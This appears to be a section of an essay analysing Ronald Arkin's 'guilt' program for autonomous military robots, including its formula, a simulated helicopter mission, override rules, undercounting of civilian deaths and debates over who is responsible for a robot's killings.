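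*The role of measurement in moral injury care* (Griffin, Warner and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative study in which 5.9% of American combat veterans screened positive for moral injury and another 4.1% had milder symptoms. The paper's own analysis covers 645 combat veterans, healthcare workers and emergency responders who had been through an event that could cause moral injury. About 75% had minimal symptoms, 20% moderate and 5% severe. Two of the statements that the moderate and severe groups endorsed most strongly were "I feel guilty" and "I think about how I should have been able to do more".

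Severe symptoms were rarer among Swedish veterans. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* (2025), 504 veterans (26% of the sample) said they had faced a morally challenging situation on deployment, but only eight scored high enough to indicate moral injury. Several of their examples involved people they could not help, including a badly wounded woman whom their camp hospital would not admit. Soldiers can therefore feel guilt and distress after obeying orders as well as after breaking rules, so these feelings are an unreliable guide to who has done wrong.

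Drone crews kill from a safe distance, and Arkin worries that this produces "numbed killing", in which people feel no regret because their victims hardly seem real. The evidence is mixed. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within two years, compared with typical rates of 10% to 18% among deployed combat troops. Elsewhere, the same review describes the operators' rates as similar to those of combat troops or sometimes higher. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) reports an Israeli study of 41 drone operators, whose average levels of depression and anxiety were well short of a diagnosis, although 78% had watched battlefield scenes.

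Xue and colleagues found in their review that crews who carry out strikes report more guilt, shame and brooding afterwards than crews who only watch. This is more relevant than the findings on PTSD, depression and anxiety, which are not measures of guilt. Some people who kill from a distance evidently still feel guilt. Renic and Schwarz likewise note that the dehumanising attitudes in the American drone programme were mainly those of policymakers, while many accounts by crews describe closeness to their targets and psychological strain.

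These studies show that soldiers and drone operators can feel guilt, and that it is sometimes disabling. They don't show how well guilt restrains people in war, because none of them measured whether those who felt guilty later took more care to avoid killing civilians.

### The psychology that Arkin borrowed

Arkin wants robots to be free of anger and fear, yet he also tried to give one a form of guilt. The two aims are compatible because emotions affect behaviour in different ways. Arkin, in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, uses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's division of moral emotions into four classes:

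| Class | Emotions |
|---|---|
| Condemning others | Contempt, anger, disgust |
| Self-conscious | Shame, embarrassment, guilt |
| Responding to others' suffering | Compassion |
| Praising others | Gratitude, elevation (the feeling of being uplifted by someone's goodness) |

Haidt counts anger as a moral emotion because people often feel it about an injustice. A soldier who beats a prisoner to avenge a friend may be acting on a moral emotion, so a robot with moral emotions would not necessarily be humane. Most of Moshkina and Arkin's respondents seem to have recognised this danger when they rejected anger for a military robot.

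Guilt concerns something a person has done, while shame concerns the kind of person they are. A soldier who fires at a car and finds a family inside might think "I should have waited," which is guilt, or "I am a murderer," which is shame. In a 2007 review, June Tangney and two co-authors found that guilt tends to prompt people to confess, apologise and repair the harm, while shame more often makes them hide, deny what happened or blame someone else.

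This explains why Arkin chose guilt. His program, which restricts a robot's weapons after unexpected harm, copies the link between a harmful act and more cautious behaviour without needing to copy the suffering. That may be an advantage over human guilt in war, where the harm is often impossible to repair. People in Griffin and colleagues' severe group felt guilty but also helpless and withdrawn from others. The researchers suggest that moral distress can be useful when it leads someone to make amends, but disabling when it is severe.

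Compassion can prevent the first death, but guilt normally comes after it. People can partly overcome this delay by imagining how guilty they would feel, but a program that reacts only to harm already done cannot. A robot with this kind of guilt would still need something else to stop it from attacking the first family.

### When nobody has to kill or grieve

The emotions of those who fight may also affect whether a country goes to war and how long the war lasts. Countries are restrained by the fear of losing soldiers, but also because somebody has to do the killing and live with it afterwards. If machines take over the killing, a government could fight without asking its citizens to kill anyone.

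Renic and Schwarz come closest to making this argument. They contend that autonomous weapons remove occasions for moral doubt and so make it easier to expand killing. As evidence, they quote President Obama, who later said of the American drone programme that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". He said he had to impose reforms to remind everyone involved that it was not target practice. Obama approved the campaign, so his account is valuable, but it concerns how often the United States carried out strikes in a conflict it had already joined. It also shows that a leader can notice the danger and respond to it without having killed anyone in person.

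Presidents and ministers rarely kill in person, so robots would change little about their own experience of war. But if robots did the fighting, there would be fewer veterans to tell the public what they did and saw. Some veterans turn against the war they fought in. Wayne Smith, an American medic in Vietnam, later described how the body count had corrupted his comrades' values.

Human armies also wear out. Arkin reports that the United States lost 504,000 men to psychiatric collapse in the Second World War, and that one study found psychiatric trauma in 98% of surviving troops after 60 days of continuous combat. He presents these figures as a reason to use robots, and sparing people that suffering would be a real benefit. But exhaustion limits how long a government can keep fighting, and a robot army would not have that limit, though no one has measured how much this would prolong wars.

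Grief can push people towards violence as well as peace. The troops in Iraq who had lost a comrade reported more violations, and people in a country that loses soldiers may want revenge. In Lin-Greenberg's wargame, only the teams that had lost an aircrew proposed military strikes. Sending machines instead of soldiers could therefore weaken one reason to stop a war, but it could also remove a reason to escalate it.

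## How Arkin's guilt program works

Guilt is the only emotion Arkin modelled for a military robot. In *An ethical adaptor* (2009), Arkin and Ulam described a prototype that uses guilt to change a robot's behaviour during a mission. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner later gave a fuller account, with formulas and a worked example, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. Their program, called the ethical adaptor, keeps a running total of guilt and takes weapons away from the robot as the total rises. They tested it in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. In his final report to the US Army, Arkin called the result a "proof of concept demonstration".

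Moshkina and Arkin's respondents favored sympathy more than guilt. Arkin and colleagues wanted to include compassion too, but found few psychological models of it that a programmer could use. They argue that a robot would show compassion anyway if it strictly obeyed the laws of war, because those laws already protect civilians and the wounded. But compassion also sometimes leads soldiers to spare an enemy the law would allow them to kill. Arkin later hoped to add compassion, empathy and remorse to robots that look after children or old people. By 2019 he was working on robots outside the military. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a three-year project on how a robot could reconcile ethical theories that recommend different actions.

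### The check before each attack

The adaptor relies on another part of the robot, called the ethical governor. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack, and the governor either allows or blocks it. The governor first checks the attack against a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks it if it would break any of them. It also blocks any attack that an order doesn't require. If the attack passes both tests, the governor searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little incidental harm as possible. How much harm it allows depends on military necessity, meaning how important destroying the target is to the mission. In one simulation, loosely based on a real event, a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The control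 software proposed to fire, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. The design assumes that a robot can reliably tell fighters from civilians, which Arkin and colleagues accepted was beyond the technology of the time in most situations.

### From unexpected harm to fewer weapons

The governor can approve an attack that then kills people it did not expect to kill. The adaptor responds to such mistakes in six steps:

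1. Before the robot fires, the governor estimates the incidental harm. It considers casualties among noncombatants, casualties on the robot's own side and damage to civilian buildings.
2. After the attack, the robot estimates the harm it actually did, using its sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence.
3. The adaptor compares the two estimates. If the actual harm is worse than the prediction by more than a set margin, it calculates an amount of guilt.
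4. It adds this amount to the total for the mission.
5. Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. The adaptor disables every class whose threshold the total has passed.
6. At the maximum, it disables all the weapons.

The comparison in the third step is a simple subtraction. If d is the actual harm of some kind, d̂ the predicted harm and t the margin, the adaptor adds guilt when

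**d − d̂ > t**

A designer who wanted the robot to react to every unexpected noncombatant casualty would set the margin for those casualties to zero. The robot's guilt level would then rise if it caused two casualties after predicting one, but not after predicting three.

The adaptor also raises the robot's guilt total when operators or other friendly personnel report that the robot acted badly. These reports matter because a drone may have no way of detecting who was inside a building it has just destroyed.

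The robot's guilt level never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes. Human guilt often eases once someone has apologised or repaired the harm. Arkin and colleagues looked at a model of guilt from research on prejudice, in which guilty people avoid those they have wronged until they get a chance to make amends, and then want contact with them again. The robot cannot make amends in this way, and attacking carefully later does not restore its weapons. Once all its weapons are disabled, it may stay in the field, but only for unarmed work such as reconnaissance.

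Because guilt can only rise, a false report of civilian deaths leaves the robot with too few weapons. Failing to notice real deaths is more dangerous, because guilt doesn't rise and the robot remains fully armed.

The order in which the adaptor disables weapons can also make the robot much less effective. When Arkin's group tested the governor, they used invented figures in which a 500-pound guided bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered noncombatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and a danger radius of 20 feet, and a chain gun had a 2% chance and a radius of one foot. With numbers like these, a robot that has lost its bombs is far less dangerous to bystanders with each shot, but it may have to attack the same target several times.

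### Where the formula came from

To decide how much guilt to add, Arkin and colleagues adapted a model by the psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck. Smits and De Boeck had asked 270 high school students how they would react in ten situations that might make someone feel guilty. Their model gives the probability P that a particular person will feel guilty in a particular situation:

**logit(P) = a(β − θ)**

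The logit of a probability P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). It is zero when P is 50%, positive above that and negative below. β is the power of the situation to make people feel guilty, and θ is the person's guilt threshold, which is low for people who feel guilty easily. The weight a sets how sharply the probability changes with the difference between β and θ.

If a is 1, someone whose threshold equals the power of the situation has a 50% chance of feeling guilty. The chance rises to 73% if the situation is one unit stronger than the threshold, and to 88% if it is two units stronger.

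Smits and De Boeck also broke β down into parts. A situation makes people feel guiltier if it involves breaking a norm, if it keeps them worrying about what they did, and if it makes them want to put things right. They wrote this as a weighted sum:

**β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + … + τ**

Each numbered β is the strength of one component in that situation, each σ is that component's weight, and τ is a constant. Worrying was the most important component.

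The robot's version looks almost the same:

**Guilt = a(β − θ)**

Arkin and colleagues kept the right-hand side, but the symbols now stand for different things.

| Symbol | For a person | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| β | Power of a situation to make people feel guilty | Weighted sum of the harm done by an attack |
| θ | How much it takes to make this person feel guilty | A threshold set for each robot before the mission |
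| a | How sharply the chance of guilt depends on β − θ | A discount between 0 and 1 for important missions |
| τ | A constant | An amount based on input from the operator |
| Result | Probability of feeling guilty | Points added to the guilt total |

The most important change is to the result. Unlike a probability, which cannot exceed 100%, the robot's guilt has no upper limit and can build up from one attack to the next. This makes it suitable for a running total, but it also means that the psychologists' data do not support the robot's numbers.

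Lowering the weight a also has a different effect in the robot, where it always moves the guilt from a harmful attack towards zero. In the original model, it moves the probability of guilt towards 50%, which makes guilt more likely for someone whose threshold is higher than the power of the situation.

Arkin and colleagues replaced norm violation, worrying and the wish to put things right with four measures of harm. They kept only the general psychological idea that guilt depends on how bad an event was compared with a threshold. They state that the robot feels nothing and that "guilt" is their name for the value of a variable that changes what the robot does. This is functional guilt, a state that affects behaviour in some of the ways guilt does, whether or not anybody feels it.

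### The simulated mission

In the published example, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones where it has orders to attack enemy fighters. It carries precision-guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, each in its own class. The maximum guilt is 100, and a is 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance.

The helicopter drops a bomb on an enemy unit in the first zone after predicting no harm to noncombatants and no excessive damage to buildings. Nearby troops then find that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the helicopter's sensors show that the bomb also badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor calculates guilt from four kinds of harm.

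| Kind of harm | Weight (σ) | Amount | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what military necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The points add up to 77, and the discount for the importance of the mission reduces them:

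**0.75 × (2×1 + 1×50 + 1×25) = 57.75**

This is above the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them. In the second zone, the helicopter has to use a Hellfire missile and again harms more noncombatants than it predicted. The total reaches 100 and the adaptor disables every weapon, including the chain gun.

Arkin and colleagues stress that they chose all of these numbers arbitrarily and do not recommend them for real missions. They suggest that developers could find better values by running many simulations, or eventually by having the software learn them. The example shows that the program can carry out its steps in the right order. It does not show that a robot with the program would kill fewer civilians than one without it, because it does not compare the two.

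It also does not show the intended gradual disarmament. The total jumps from a level that disables only the bombs to one that disables every weapon, so the robot never has to fight with just its chain gun.

Without the report from troops on the ground, the adaptor would have had information only about the building, and the guilt from the first strike would have been 0.75 × 25 = 18.75. The bombs might then have stayed available for the second attack. Many drone strikes take place where the attacker has no troops nearby, and the adaptor would be weakest there.

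### What the example leaves unclear

The threshold θ is in the formula but not in the calculation, which is correct only if θ is zero. If θ were 20, the first strike would add 0.75 × (77 − 20) = 42.75 points instead of 57.75. Because the robot subtracts θ separately for each incident, a series of small mistakes could add no guilt if each one stayed below θ. The formula would give a negative result for such mistakes, which would reduce the robot's total guilt. Since the total is supposed never to fall, the program presumably treats negative results as zero, but Arkin and colleagues do not mention this.

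The formula gives casualties on the robot's own side infinite weight so that a single one takes guilt straight to the maximum. This causes a different problem when there are none, because the formula then multiplies infinity by zero, which has no defined value in ordinary arithmetic. Most computers return an error value called "not a number" for this product. Adding anything to that value also gives "not a number", and a test of whether it exceeds a threshold comes out false. A program that followed the formula literally could therefore leave every weapon on, however many civilians the robot had killed. The published result of 57.75 shows that the simulation avoided this, probably by treating the product as zero. A separate rule that disables all weapons after any casualty on the robot's own side would be simpler and safer.

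The two deaths also count as two in the row for noncombatant casualties, but as one in the row for casualties beyond what military necessity allows. Arkin and colleagues explain that the robot predicted no harm and caused a low level of harm, which they treat as an error of a single magnitude. They seem to be counting steps on a scale rather than people. They tested the governor with such a scale, which had four levels of collateral damage: none, low, medium and high.

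If the adaptor counted people instead, the result would be

**0.75 × (2×1 + 2×50 + 1×25) = 95.25**

That one attack would leave the helicopter less than five points from losing all its weapons. Counting steps also means that the number of deaths matters little within each level. A third death would add only 0.75 points if the harm still counted as "low", but at least 38.25 if it raised the harm to "medium". Arkin and colleagues do not say where one level ends and the next begins, so a designer could greatly change the robot's behaviour by moving the boundary.

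It is also unclear what counts as excessive. The adaptor is supposed to react when actual harm exceeds the prediction, but the two heaviest rows in the table refer to harm beyond what military necessity allows. If an important target justifies ten civilian deaths, and the robot predicts none but causes two, the harm exceeds the prediction but is well within the limit.

This could change the result of the example. In the tests of the governor, a target of medium importance justified low or even medium collateral damage. If the same limits applied to the helicopter, neither the deaths nor the building would be excessive, and only the two deaths would add guilt, for a total of 1.5 points (0.75 × 2). Arkin and colleagues evidently meant the larger figure, because they link the excess to the error in the robot's prediction. But someone who built the system from the table's description could get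 the smaller one.

It is also unclear whether deaths the robot correctly predicted add any guilt. The adaptor begins its calculation only when the outcome is worse than predicted, yet the row with a weight of 1 counts every noncombatant casualty, expected or not. Even if expected deaths do add guilt, they add very little. On a mission of medium importance, it would take 134 of them to push the total past the maximum, but only one casualty on the robot's own side.

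Arkin and colleagues describe the second strike but don't calculate how many points it added. It had to add at least 42.25 to bring the total to 100. If the missile damaged no buildings and the robot was again wrong by one step, six noncombatant casualties would have brought the total to only 99.75, so it would have taken seven to disable all the weapons. Fewer would have been enough if the robot's error was larger or the missile also wrecked a building.

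### How the importance of the mission changes the result

Arkin and colleagues use three values for the discount a. The table repeats the calculation for the first strike with each value to show how much the result depends on a. "People" means that the two deaths count as two units of excess harm instead of one step on the scale. The last column gives the number of such strikes needed to push the total above 100 when harm is counted in steps.

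| Importance of mission | a | Guilt, counting steps | Guilt, counting people | Strikes to pass 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 127 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 95.25 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 63.5 | 3 |

On a mission of high importance, the robot could kill six noncombatants and badly damage three buildings before it lost all its weapons. On missions of low or medium importance, it would stop after four deaths and two buildings. Those two levels would differ only in which weapons the robot lost along the way. In the published run, 57.75 points disabled the bombs but not the missiles. A total of 77 might have disabled the missiles too, and 38.5 might have left the bombs available.

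The discount follows from the laws of war, which allow more incidental harm when the military advantage is greater. Arkin and colleagues accept that a robot on a high-priority mission should be able to cause significant collateral damage without gaining much guilt. But they count military necessity twice. The governor already allows more harm for an important target, so less of the harm counts as excessive. The adaptor then discounts the remaining excess again.

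The second discount, for the mission's importance, may be reasonable if the guilt total measures how much wrong the robot has done. But the mission's importance is irrelevant if the total is meant to warn that the robot's predictions are unreliable. A robot that expected no deaths and caused two has made the same error however important the mission was, and its next prediction is just as likely to be wrong. The heavy weights on unexpected harm suggest that the program is mainly meant to give this kind of warning.

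### Overriding the robot's guilt

An operator can cancel the effects of guilt and give the robot its weapons back, as happens in the published simulation. Arkin and colleagues refer to earlier work for the rules on doing so. That work deals with how people might take responsibility for an armed robot.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) proposes that anyone who wants the robot to fire against the governor's decision would need a second person to agree, ideally an immediate superior. Each would have to enter a separate code. The screen would list every rule the attack might break and explain why, and the operator would have to tick off each one. The system would then automatically notify higher authorities, military lawyers and international authorities, so that nobody could override the rules in secret.

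Once people have overridden the governor, the robot no longer counts as autonomous. It becomes an extension of the soldier, as Moshkina and Arkin's survey defined that phrase, and the people who ordered the override take full responsibility for what it does. Stopping an attack is much easier, because a single operator can do it immediately, without a code from anyone else.

Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overrides that allow a robot to fire, and suggest that it may be wiser to leave them out. The robot could then make mistakes only by holding its fire. The same reasoning applies to overrides that restore weapons the robot's guilt has disabled. A commander is most likely to want the weapons back in the middle of a battle that is going badly, shortly after the robot's predictions have proved wrong. Requiring a second person's approval would slow the decision, but a superior in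 the same battle may be under the same pressure.

The 2009 design also has a flaw, because both kinds of override work by reversing the governor's decision, whether that decision is to refuse an attack or to permit one. Suppose an operator uses the override to stop an attack, and the governor then detects a hospital near the target and withdraws its own permission. If the reversal is still in place, the governor's refusal becomes permission to fire. A real system would need a separate stop command that no later change could reverse.

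### The missing review

If nobody overrides the adaptor, the weapons stay off until people have reviewed the mission. In the original plan, the review would reset the total and look for the causes of the unexpected harm. It could also add new prohibitions to the governor's list so that the robot would not repeat the mistake. A review of the helicopter's first strike might have led to a rule against using large bombs within a certain distance of houses.

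The adaptor is the only part of the robot's ethical software that Arkin and colleagues would allow to change its rules through experience. It could do so only between missions, and the operator would have to receive an explanation of each change before sending the robot out again. These limits were partly a response to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had argued that it is unfair to blame an operator for what a learning machine does, because the operator can no longer predict its behavior. Written rules that a person can read and correct avoid much of that problem.

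Arkin and colleagues designed this review but did not build it. This is a large gap, because the review would let the robot learn from what it had done. The working program records that an attack went wrong and by how much, but it does not determine why. Perhaps the helicopter had an outdated map of where people lived, or underestimated the blast. If so, it would have made the second attack with the same map or the same error, and only a smaller weapon would have limited the damage. In the simulation, even the smaller weapon harmed more people than the robot had predicted.

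## Objections to a guilty robot, and the replies

Clearer definitions and a working review could fill many of the gaps in Arkin's program, but critics also have objections that would apply to a well-written version.

### A counter that trips a switch

A guilty person understands that they have wronged somebody and feels bad about it. Arkin's robot adds points to a total and loses weapons as the total rises, much as drivers lose their licences when they collect too many penalty points. Such points are not a feeling, and Arkin and colleagues do not claim that the robot feels anything.

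The word "guilt" might still be fair if it refers to what guilt does. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, uses "machine guilt" for a state that makes a robot correct its errors. The robot must represent that an action was wrong and how serious the wrong was, and those representations must change how it judges future actions. Arkin's working program does not meet even this definition, which does not require the robot to feel pain or anything else. The program roughly represents the wrong and its seriousness, but it removes weapons without changing how the robot judges its next attack. Arkin and colleagues did not build the review that was meant to make that change.

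Sharkey thinks the real value of the work is that it adds safety constraints to armed robots, and that engineers should describe it that way. He objects that words such as "guilt" and "humane" make a more interesting story but confuse the safety issues and "create false expectations". He also fears that armed forces could use the idea of a robot with a conscience to calm political opposition while civilians go on dying. Arkin concedes a related danger with robots in general, that artificial emotions encourage people to become attached to the machines, sometimes harmfully. His remedy is to build models of morality into the robot, but that would not correct a legislator who already believes the robot has a conscience.

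The name "guilt" can also mislead engineers. A person's guilt is about what that person did, and the adaptor likewise disarms only the robot that caused the harm. But other robots with the same map or target-recognition software may have the same fault. When aviation regulators suspect a design fault, they ground every aircraft of that type. Engineers who thought of the adaptor as a safety cut-off would be more likely to ask whether the other robots should stop too.

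In the published simulation, a much simpler rule could have done everything the guilt calculation did. The rule could disable the bombs after the first attack that unexpectedly killed a noncombatant, and all weapons after the second. It would have disarmed the helicopter at the same points, without any weights or discounts. A stricter rule that disabled all weapons after the first such attack would have prevented the second.

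One advantage of the points is that they can combine small harms of different kinds, such as several damaged buildings and a single death. That is useful only if designers can justify the weights, and Arkin and colleagues chose theirs arbitrarily. "Safety cut-off" is a more accurate name for the mechanism than "guilt", which mainly reflects where the idea came from.

### Restraint that comes after the deaths

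In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) objects that guilt software can act only after a robot has committed an atrocity. Arkin admits this but replies that the robot could learn to avoid similar situations. LaGrandeur doubts that it would learn much, since few battlefield situations are identical, and asks how many atrocities one robot would have to commit before it had enough examples.

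This is a good objection to relying on the new rules a review would write. It is a weaker objection to taking away the robot's weapons, because that limits the harm the robot can do in any later situation, even one unlike the first.

Arkin and colleagues defend their program modestly, saying that letting a robot disarm itself after an unexpected result is "better than not having provided such a mechanism at all". How much better depends on why the attack went wrong. If the cause was bad luck, the next attack is no more dangerous than the first, and disarming the robot saves lives only by reducing the number of attacks. If the cause was a fault in the robot, the first mistake is a sign that later attacks may go wrong too.

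Suppose one robot in ten has a fault that makes half of its attacks kill civilians unexpectedly, while 8% of the other robots' attacks do. (An older study by the research organisation CNA found that about 8% of American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2011 appeared to cause civilian casualties.) The chance that a randomly chosen robot's first attack kills civilians unexpectedly is then 12%. If it does, the chance that the robot is faulty rises from 10% to 41%, and the chance that its next attack also kills civilians unexpectedly is 25%.

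The table shows the results of applying three rules to 100 faulty robots and 100 sound ones. Each robot has orders to make ten attacks, and a "mistake" is an attack that unexpectedly kills civilians.

| Rule | Mistakes by faulty robots | Mistakes by sound robots | Sound robots disarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 500 | 80 | 0 |
| All weapons off after the second mistake | 199 | 75 | 19 |
| All weapons off after the first mistake | 100 | 57 | 57 |

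The strictest rule prevents four fifths of the faulty robots' mistakes, but it also disarms more than half of the sound robots. It cannot prevent any robot's first mistake, so the governor and the people who send the robot are responsible for preventing that one. Because guilt acts only after a mistake, it should not be the only safeguard, but this does not justify leaving out a cut-off.

### Deaths the robot does not know about

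The figures in the table are for a robot that learns of every mistake, but armed forces often learn of civilian deaths late or not at all.

A robot with a guilt program would need information about civilian casualties before its next attack, but official findings can take more than a year to become public. In April 2025, three American air strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians and injured 243, according to a Pentagon review described by the Associated Press in *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen in 2025* (2026). The reviewers used intelligence, imagery and open-source reporting, and their findings became public sixteen months after the strikes. Two of the strikes caused more than 140 of the deaths, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars, which records civilian deaths from air strikes, had already documented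 the campaign strike by strike.

In many other cases, the official count has stayed far below the independent one. Airwars tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the American-led coalition's actions against Islamic State, while the coalition admitted 1,437 casualties. For the 2017 battle of Raqqa, the Pentagon listed 162 dead, while Airwars and Amnesty International documented more than 1,600, according to The World's *Pentagon’s civilian death count was off by a factor of 10* (2019). Most of them died when buildings collapsed on them, where an aerial camera could not have counted them.

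Outsiders have often had to report civilian harm first. Chris Woods, the founder of Airwars, told The Intercept (2021) there was no evidence that the US command responsible for Yemen had ever reported harming civilians there unless the media or campaigners had prompted it. The official figures for 2025 are also incomplete. The US military has not accounted for dozens of victims, according to Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*. The Pentagon's total also leaves out everyone killed in the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

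These gaps depend on what a military admits, so they include deaths that it knew about but disputed, and the independent totals are estimates. But missing many deaths would badly weaken any cut-off. If the robots in the example noticed only one mistake in ten, the 100 faulty robots would make about 400 mistakes instead of 100, even if each were disarmed after the first mistake it noticed.

A robot could also see a body and fail to count a civilian death. In November 2015, American forces struck a building in Ramadi, Iraq, after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. A military review later found that the object was a child, who died in the strike, according to documents that The New York Times obtained. A robot that made this mistake would probably assess the damage with the same cameras and software. If it still classified the child as an object, the harm would match its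 prediction, so its guilt would not increase.

The same thing would happen if the robot mistook a farmer for a fighter and never corrected the error. People also make this mistake. According to Just Security, a CNA report on Pakistan found that the US government wrongly counted some casualties as combatants. The adaptor would therefore often miss cases of misidentification, which is a major cause of civilian casualties according to research cited by Renic and Schwarz.

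Arkin and colleagues' best reply is that troops and operators can also report harm. This works when people are nearby to look. Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA report, found that drone operators in Pakistan sometimes could not assess the damage, especially when they relied mainly on aerial surveillance, according to Airwars. Reports from residents or journalists may arrive long after the mission has ended, and the people who check them may have less time for each one. The Pentagon has cut key civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to Turse (2026) in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*.

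Arkin and colleagues say that their system becomes less destructive when outcomes are uncertain. But in the program they describe, uncertainty adds no guilt, so a robot with no information about who was inside a building it struck can still use its weapons. A safer design would disable the bombs after any strike on a building where people might have been, until somebody had checked who was inside.

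### Important missions and the law

The adaptor's discount for important missions may seem to permit less care for civilians, but the law of war also takes military importance into account. Its principle of proportionality prohibits attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker expects.

The legal test concerns what a commander could expect before the attack, while the adaptor responds to the actual result. A commander who carefully predicted no deaths and then killed two people may have broken no law, but the robot's guilt would still increase. This is reasonable because a wrong prediction is worth acting on even when nobody has committed a crime.

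The discount is harder to defend. In law, the expected advantage helps determine whether an attack may go ahead, but the adaptor applies it to a mistake the robot has already made. A better program would use the mistake to correct its next prediction. After predicting no deaths and killing two people, the helicopter should predict more deaths from another bomb near houses. That risk might still be justified if the target is important enough. The target's importance would then count only once, when a person or machine decides whether to attack.

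Even that decision is difficult to turn into numbers. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) lists factors it depends on, including the purpose of destroying the target, the weapons available, other ways of achieving the same aim, and whether there will be another chance to attack. Sharkey adds that no accepted measure exists for comparing civilian lives with military advantage, so commanders must use their judgement. A discount of 0.75 or 0.5 makes such a judgement look more exact than it is.

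The override is less objectionable in principle, because identifiable people take over the decision and accept responsibility for it. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, in *Ethical Robots*, that automatic reports to military lawyers would "hopefully" discourage soldiers from using it illegally. This depends on whether the lawyers have the time and authority to act on the reports. The override also shows how little the program resembles a conscience, since a robot would resume firing once its weapons were restored, while a soldier who could not bear to continue might refuse the order.

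### Losing weapons in the middle of a fight

A robot that disarms itself may leave people unprotected. Under Arkin's weights, a single casualty on the robot's own side raises its guilt to the maximum. If it accidentally wounded one soldier in a patrol it was defending, it would lose every weapon while the enemy was still firing at the others. Civilians could suffer in the same way if the robot was guarding their village.

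An enemy might also try to exploit the robot's restraint. Sharkey worries that enemies could trick a robot into killing civilians, and Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, expect some fighters to use human shields to deter attacks or cause outrage. Human armies that obey the law already face this problem. The adaptor could make it worse, because civilian deaths would also put the robot out of action for the rest of the mission.

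The reply is that a robot can be left defenceless, since nobody is inside it. Commanders who know that it may lose its weapons can keep other forces ready. Removing the weapons in stages is also better here than shutting them all down at once, because a robot that has lost its bombs might still be able to protect a patrol with its gun. The objection is a good reason not to make such a robot anyone's only protection, but every rule that restrains an army carries some risk for that army's own side.

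### Who can answer for a robot's killings

Guilt normally belongs to someone others can blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be put on trial for it:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. This is the least respect we owe our enemies.
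2. The programmers are not responsible if they gave warning of the machine's limits and could not predict or control what it would choose.
3. The commander is not responsible either, once the machine really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to send such machines to war.

Sparrow accepts that people could lock up or destroy a robot, but he thinks this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us. If we later discovered it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. Sharkey makes the same point by imagining someone who threatens to break the door off a washing machine unless it removes stains properly. Arkin's robot would not suffer from losing its weapons, so its guilt program does not make it punishable in Sparrow's sense.

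Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to take the blame. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and forced them to fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out, because they armed the children and knew what was likely to happen. Someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets them drive off alone is likewise responsible if the learner crashes.

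This convincingly answers Sparrow's claim about commanders. People can be responsible for a danger they knowingly create even if they do not control exactly what follows. An officer who sends out a robot that may attack surrendering people has created such a danger.

Simpson and Müller concede that some deaths may be nobody's fault. If engineers build a bridge to a proper standard and it collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, nobody is to blame. A robot that met a proper standard could also kill a civilian without anyone deserving blame. Simpson and Müller would accept such deaths only if the robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and if the risk was as low as technology allowed. They want governments to set and enforce that standard.

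Cogley replies that the same argument would excuse human soldiers. Even if better training made an army safer for civilians, we would still want to know whether a soldier who committed a war crime deserved blame. This objection is fair for a machine with something like human judgement. A robot with Arkin's program is much more like the bridge, and its guilt total records a product's malfunctions.

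Regulators cannot tell from one robot's record whether that type of robot is safe enough. Simpson and Müller make this point about a malaria drug that sometimes causes hallucinations. To judge whether the drug meets its standard, regulators need to know how many people took it and how many of them hallucinated. They would likewise need the records of every robot of the same type, including the missions on which nothing went wrong.

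Cogley defends robot guilt more directly, arguing that a future robot able to respond to moral criticism could deserve blame within its own area of work. He adds that people could do something like punish it, and that it would learn from this even though it felt no pain. But correcting the robot does not settle whether someone should have sent it. The families of the dead soldiers could reasonably demand an answer from the commander even if the robot never made the same mistake again.

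### Whether the robot's guilt would protect its commanders

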